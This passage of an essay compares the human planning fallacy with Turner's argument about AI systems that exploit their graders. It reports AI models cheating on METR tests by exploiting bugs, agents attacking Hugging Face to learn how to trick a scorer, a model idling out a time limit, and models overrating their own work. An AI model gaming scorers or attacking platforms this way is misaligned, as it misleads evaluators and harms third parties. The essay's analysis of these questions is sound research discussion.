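A more realistic forecast might also be less motivating. Someone who expects to finish on Friday may work harder than someone who expects to finish the following Wednesday. The evidence for this is weak. Wiese and colleagues note that changes to people's plans usually affect their forecasts more than their finishing times. When Byram offered a reward for speed, people predicted that they would fold faster, but they didn't. In the fourth backward-planning experiment, the group with the latest forecasts finished earliest.

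Realism may have more effect on whether people start at all. A woman who expects to write a novel in a year might never begin if a friend persuades her that it will take four. Although the friend's forecast is correct, it leaves her worse off unless she would have regretted spending four years on the novel.

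## Do people exploit their own judgement when they plan?

A woman who starts a novel because she wrongly expects it to take a year may later be glad of her mistake, but she didn't go looking for it. Alex Turner's argument about AI depends on this difference between benefiting from an error and searching for one. In several posts from 2022, he criticised AI designs that train a plan generator to aim only for high ratings from an evaluator, which he calls the grader. A plan that fools the grader meets that aim as well as a plan that deserves its rating, so the generator will search for the grader's errors.

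Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son has been neglecting his schoolwork. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the boy does his homework either way. But if he cares about ratings, he gradually learns what raises them. His mother has a crush on his gym teacher and rates his day a little higher when he has spent time near the teacher, so he does more of that and less homework. If he cares about working hard, he could still learn this about her ratings, but it wouldn't help him do what he cares about.

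Turner thinks people plan like the boy who cares about working hard. They do rate their plans, and he has no objection to this. He made that clear in December 2022 by defining "grader optimization" as planning in which a high rating is the planner's main or only aim. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using his judgement to have a good day. He would be a grader optimizer only if his sole aim in life were to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. He also describes a man who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds, and who studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself. That man is exploiting his own judgement, but few people are like him.

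People also don't usually consider many plans. Turner says that he considers at most three in most planning sessions, and that planning depends mostly on the habits of thought that bring sensible plans to mind. People can also think about their own thinking, so someone who knows that every holiday looks affordable after two glasses of wine can wait until morning to book one. She has a reason to wait if she wants a holiday she can afford, whereas if she only wanted to feel that she could afford it, she would have a reason to drink the wine first.

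### When one motive has to persuade another

Turner accepts that people can be fooled. A commenter imagined the hard-working boy reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the boy could make this mistake. But the boy considers surgery because he wants to work harder, and he would drop the idea if someone explained what it would do to him.

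Turner also concedes that people sometimes exploit errors in their own judgement. He thinks of a mind as a collection of motives that favour different plans. Suppose someone wants a golden laptop but also cares about helping people. Her wish for luxury may lead her to think that buying the laptop will stimulate the economy and so help others, because that thought makes the plan appeal to her concern for other people. One part of her mind is then giving another an adversarial input. Turner says this is what people usually call motivated reasoning.

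The woman who looked for a gym contract that her own budget check would miss did much the same thing. In the laptop case, a friend might test the buyer's motive by pointing out that she could buy an ordinary laptop and give the difference to charity, which would help people more. This should interest her if she really wanted the laptop for the sake of the economy. If she replies that gold doesn't rust, she has probably moved on to the next argument that might work.

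Turner guesses that this kind of self-deception should disappear once a mind is intelligent enough to find a compromise between its motives. For example, someone who openly allows herself £500 a year for luxuries no longer has to pass them off as charity. This guess could be wrong, because intelligence also helps people think of better excuses.

### From overrated plans to exploited judgement

One can argue against Turner from two premises that the evidence supports fairly well: people judge plans they have proposed themselves, and the plans they choose tend to turn out worse than they expected. The conclusion would be that whatever part of a person proposes plans is exploiting the part that judges them.

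Disappointing plans don't show that people exploit their own judgement, because the optimizer's curse also leads to disappointment when people simply pick the best-looking plan and never search for one that would mislead them. The argument needs the further premise that people's search is directed, meaning that they come up with particular plans because their judgement overrates them.

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a student revises a research proposal many times and keeps every change that makes it look better to her. Early on, 40% of the changes she tries are real improvements, and another 10% only hide a weakness, for example by replacing a specific promise with a vague one. She rejects the rest, so one in five of the changes she keeps only hides a weakness. Later, when she has made most of the real improvements, only 2% of the changes she tries improve the proposal, while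 10% still hide a weakness, so five in six of the changes she keeps only hide a weakness.

A planner who keeps revising her proposal never aims at her own blind spots, so she isn't exploiting them in the sense used here. But if she revises for long enough, she will end up with a proposal whose remaining flaws are mostly ones she can't see. She would also seem to have considered only one plan, when she had tried hundreds of small variations.

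### What directed search would predict

If people searched for errors in their own judgement to exploit, we would expect them to overrate their plans more after a longer search and when they have more to gain from believing in them. They would make their largest errors where their judgement is weakest, because those errors are the easiest to find. Correcting one error would lead them to look for another.

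The planning experiments didn't vary how many plans people considered, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a longer search. They do show that people can be too optimistic with almost no search, as with the assigned tutorial. Among public projects, longer searches probably lead to more overrating, but selection would have that effect even if forecasters were honest, so this pattern isn't evidence of directed search.

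The evidence about stakes may support directed search less than it first appears to. People gave more optimistic forecasts when Byram paid them for speed and when they expected a tax refund, but their wishes seem to have changed how they judged a fixed plan. In directed search, the planner's judgement keeps the same flaw, and the planner moves towards plans that take advantage of it. To detect directed search, a researcher could offer people several tasks, including one they have learned they tend to underestimate, and see whether more of them choose it when a short forecast earns them money.

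People also make larger errors where they know less, as with large software projects compared with small tasks, but the length of those projects could explain this without directed search. Directed search predicts that people will prefer a vague project to a well-understood one because it is vague. Someone might choose to write an enormous book over ten articles because she can't picture how much work the book will be, but she might also just want to write a book.

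Corrections provide the best evidence against directed search. When students connected their past record with the tutorial, the average bias in their forecasts almost disappeared. In one study, listing expected purchases roughly doubled people's forecasts of a week's spending. People didn't find another reason to return to the more pleasant figure in either case, but they had little opportunity to, because they made only one forecast after the correction. A stricter test would correct people's forecasts several times and let them change the plan after each correction.

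The three researchers in Raemon's puzzle exercise came closest to looking for a replacement, because they kept finding new assumptions that would make their plans work. But they wanted to solve the puzzle and would soon find out whether they had, so a false assumption was no use to them. Any good problem solver would also look for another approach after one fails.

### Ignoring the record and paying for checks

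People's behaviour outside these experiments gives evidence on both sides. They often ignore information that would make their forecasts more realistic. Students who remembered finishing most of their projects late still expected to meet their next deadline, and Kahneman's team carried on after hearing how other curriculum teams had fared. If these people cared only about accuracy, they were very careless. But someone who never thinks of her record will make the same forecast as someone who wants to keep a high opinion of her plan. The students readily used their records once the experimenters had connected them to the new forecast, which suggests that many had not thought of doing so.

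But people also pay for checks that might spoil their plans. A couple who love a house may pay a surveyor to look for damp. If they only wanted to think highly of the house, they would have no reason to spend the money. If their beliefs are consistent, they can't expect the survey to raise their opinion on average, because they would already hold that higher opinion. They pay because the survey might stop them from buying a bad house. The proofreaders in Ariely and Wertenbroch's experiment likewise gave themselves deadlines when they didn't have to.

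People may pay for a check because someone else requires it, as when a mortgage lender insists on a survey, or they may choose a checker who is likely to agree with them. Suppose the couple keep hiring surveyors until the fourth one says the roof is sound. They would have judged the roof better if they had stopped after the first survey and believed it. Paying for checks is evidence against self-exploitation only when people choose checks that could go against them and take notice of the result.

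Expertise didn't prevent optimism in the curriculum expert or the most practised pianists, and well-prepared business owners were as confident as badly prepared ones. Weather forecasters do better, probably because they get daily feedback. Raemon's more experienced group also did better, but it was too small to prove much. So practice with prompt feedback seems to help more than expertise alone.

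There is even less evidence about cognitive ability. Most people in the planning experiments were university students, who differ too little in ability for these studies to reveal much about its effect. Showing clearly that cleverer people make better forecasts would still not be enough to support Turner's guess. He would also need to show that greater ability improves people's skill at spotting bad plans more than their skill at making bad plans look good.

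### Does it help to consider only a few plans?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that considering two or three plans does not in itself make planning safer. Those plans are not a random sample, so their safety depends on how the planner came up with them. In the research proposal example, an adviser who sees only the student's final draft and one alternative can't tell from the number of drafts how much searching went into them.

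Turner could answer that the way people produce plans makes disastrous errors unlikely. One commenter gave an example with GPT-3, an early large language model. Asking it to write an essay praising a company will usually produce a reasonable result. The commenter expected that searching for the text of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model scores as most probable would instead produce something like the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. On this view, a person's habits keep her among sensible plans, and her judgement only has to choose between them. But Turner would then be accepting Shah's point that the small number of plans is not what protects people, because this answer relies on how they generate plans.

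Shah's other objection is that giving a planner the right motives is also difficult. The mother might try to make her son care about hard work and accidentally make him care about difficult challenges. He would then enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse marks. He wouldn't be deceiving anyone, and he would be doing well by his own standards, but his mother wouldn't have got what she wanted. Similarly, designers who meant to reward an AI system for making diamonds might sometimes reward it for making pictures of diamonds, and it could go on to make pictures.

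A commenter who defended Turner answered that a design can fail to instil the intended motives with or without a grader. If the designers succeed, a system that cares about ratings has a reason to trick people, while a system that cares about diamonds has none. Turner added that motives don't have to be perfect. One pupil may care a little more about marks and another about learning, and both will probably do well at school.

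Shah wasn't persuaded, because he thought a system with slightly wrong motives would pursue them just as hard, so small mistakes could still lead to terrible results. He also asked for an example of a rating-seeker failing that he couldn't match with one about a system with its own motives. For instance, a system that cares about diamonds might look for cheaper ways to make them and have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain. A long enough search for savings would put pressure on its idea of a diamond, much as a search for high ratings puts pressure on a grader. The defender replied that the system would want to protect its idea of a diamond because it wants diamonds. Shah claimed only that it was unclear which design was better, not that the two were the same.

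Another commenter thought that Turner's real target was simple graders that never change. A person's judgement, by contrast, draws on a huge number of past experiences, changes with new ones, and can reject a plan merely because something about it seems dishonest. A grader with the same abilities would be much harder to exploit. The commenter also argued that a system with its own idea of diamonds only appears to be free of conflict because the programmer has been left out. If the two disagree about what counts as a diamond, the programmer will still think the system has found a loophole. Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing, which he tried to clarify with the definition he added in December 2022. That definition describes what the planner is after, without assuming anything about how simple the grader is.

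This seems a fair reply about people. Someone who wanted only to feel good about her plans would be exploiting her judgement however sophisticated it was, though it might be harder to do. But the commenter's point also means that we can't learn much from evidence about people when we're considering graders simpler than a person.

### Wei Dai on dangerous ideas

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether a person who picks the best of a few plans doesn't still risk choosing one that she wrongly thinks is good. People regularly fall for scams, join cults and adopt strange ideologies while planning in the way Turner describes. Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else has worked to make a bad idea attractive. A person who loses her savings to a fraudster has met an adversarial input, but it came from the fraudster's search and not her own.

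Dai answered that many odd religions and philosophies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner agreed that this was a reason to think dangerous ideas are more common than he had supposed, but he didn't think it affected his original point. The two claims are compatible, because a man can spend twenty years reasoning his way into an absurd belief without looking for errors in his reasoning. He may have followed one convincing step after another, as the student did with her proposal.

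Dai's argument matters more for longer searches. Each person searches only a little, but people across a whole society still come upon dangerous ideas quite often. An AI system as capable as a society would presumably have to consider at least as many ideas. Good motives would then not be enough to keep it safe, because it could accidentally come upon ideas that fool it.

Dai also worried that if a system that searches for the highest-rated plan does better than one that holds back, competition will lead people to build the first kind. Turner disagreed, arguing that such a system would waste effort trying to stop its own search from exploiting errors in its judgement. He may be right about a system that can recognise its own weak points, but a company that doesn't notice them might still prefer the system with the more impressive plans.

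Dai also raised a useful comparison with grant-makers, who read many proposals, some from people trying to mislead them. Grant-makers try to make their judgement harder to fool, and nobody concludes that giving grants is hopeless. Turner agreed that this makes sense when dishonest applicants already exist, but said that nobody designing a charity from scratch would fill it with staff whose only aim was to impress the funders.

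### AI systems that look for a scorer's flaws

Recent AI systems sometimes do what Turner feared. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The cheating greatly affects how capable the model appears when METR estimates how long a task, timed by a skilled person's work, the model can complete half the time.

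| How METR counts cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

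In August, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, jointly investigated how OpenAI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform during a test in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

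This is directed search, and it is much clearer than anything in the planning experiments, but the scorer belonged to someone else. A closer human parallel is the promoter who tells a ministry that a railway will be cheap, because he also exploits someone else's judgement. People do this often, so the comparison doesn't clear them of exploiting judgement. It also leaves open whether a model exploits its own judgement when it plans for itself.

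We also can't infer the models' exact goals from their cheating. Turner distinguishes between rewarding a system during training and producing a system that seeks rewards. Training on scores might produce a model whose goal is to score highly, or one with a habit of using any shortcut that has worked before. Both would cheat in tests, but the first would also try to find new kinds of shortcuts.

Milder cases are harder to interpret. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI agents to work on tasks for a set time and do their best throughout. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, kept closely to the requested times. But in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish and then deliberately waited for the time to run out. Waiting met the time requirement, which is the easiest part of the request to measure. But the model may have had nothing useful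 left to do, and stopping early would also have broken the instruction.

### How models judge their own work

Studies of how models forecast their own success more closely resemble the research on human planners. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked other copies of each model how likely each of its attempts was to succeed. Some copies followed the work in progress, and others saw only the finished code.

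| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | Estimate from finished code | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Estimates fell as the work went on, but by about as much in the attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop gave little indication of which attempts were in trouble. Copies that saw only the finished code were optimistic again, perhaps because the code looked plausible. On average, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance.

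Asking a model to look for bugs before giving its estimate made it less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good and faulty code (11 and 12 percentage points), so the check worked like the fixed uplifts that governments add to railway budgets. The other two models lowered their estimates more for faulty code, as they should if the check is useful, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only 100 tasks.

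Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favoured their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Since the models were overconfident about other models' code too, ownership can't be the main reason for their overconfidence.

When models act on such estimates, their choices look more like honest error than exploitation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model gained $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. All the models overestimated how often they would succeed, but their choices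 were sensible given those estimates.

Suppose a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of completing a contract when the real chance is 50%. It accepts because its expected gain is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1, or 60 cents, but on average it gains nothing. An error in its judgement misled it, but it hadn't looked for one. It couldn't have exploited the error in this experiment, because it could only accept or decline the contracts it was offered.

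Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious, since its estimates of its own chances fell only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their success, though successive Claude models did improve. This gives only limited support to Turner's guess that intelligence brings better self-knowledge, and several newer generations have since replaced the models tested.

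Models, unlike people, overestimate how long their tasks will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that their estimates were four to seven times too long, often minutes for work that took seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found that most of the agents' forecasts were too long, which they describe as the reverse of the planning fallacy. The models' estimates probably come from human writing about how long such jobs take people. If so, their forecasts are too optimistic about success and too pessimistic about time, and general optimism can't explain both errors.

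Other researchers have studied whether a model favours its own answers when it acts as a judge. This bias is easy to overstate, because the model's own answer may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can fail to separate bias from quality.

A weak judge that can't solve a hard question may also pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right.

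*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes separating the two by comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 60% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 50% of the time. Only the extra ten percentage points count as favouring itself. The circus study similarly compared creators' forecasts for their own acts with their forecasts for other people's.

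A model that favours its own answers when it acts as a judge is a biased evaluator, but exploitation would begin only if something started to produce answers because the judge overrates them. This could happen without the model intending it if developers used the same judge to choose which of the model's answers to train on, because each round of training would favour the answers that the judge overrates.

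### Weak search and strong search

Suppose one plan in a million would fool a person completely. If she considers three new plans a day for fifty years, she will consider about 55,000 and have about a 5% chance of meeting one that fools her. A program with the same error rate that rates a million plans for each task has a 63% chance of meeting such a plan on every task. The person may therefore be fooled less often because she considers fewer plans, even if her judgement is no better than the program's.

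Directed search makes the difference far larger. Suppose the program can learn from each of the evaluator's reactions which half of the remaining plans contains the one that would fool the evaluator. It could then narrow a million plans to about one in twenty steps, and find a plan that the person would probably miss in a lifetime. Real evaluators seldom reveal this much at each step, but even much weaker clues would eliminate most of the search.

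The human evidence can't settle what a powerful AI planner would do. People plan with faulty judgement every day without setting out to exploit it, which counts against the idea that all planning is grader optimization. But people consider so few plans that their judgement is rarely tested hard. Turner himself is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the planner.

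His hope for AI therefore depends on what the system wants. A system that wants diamonds should avoid any search that it expects to end in a false belief about diamonds. To do so, it has to recognise when its judgement is likely to fail, and human planners such as the overconfident students and the developers in METR's trial were poor at this. A planner could protect itself without knowing exactly where its errors are, for example by stopping early or by distrusting any plan that looks far better than the rest. Researchers could test whether AI systems do this by having the same system choose from sets of three, three thousand and three million plans whose real worth the researchers already know.
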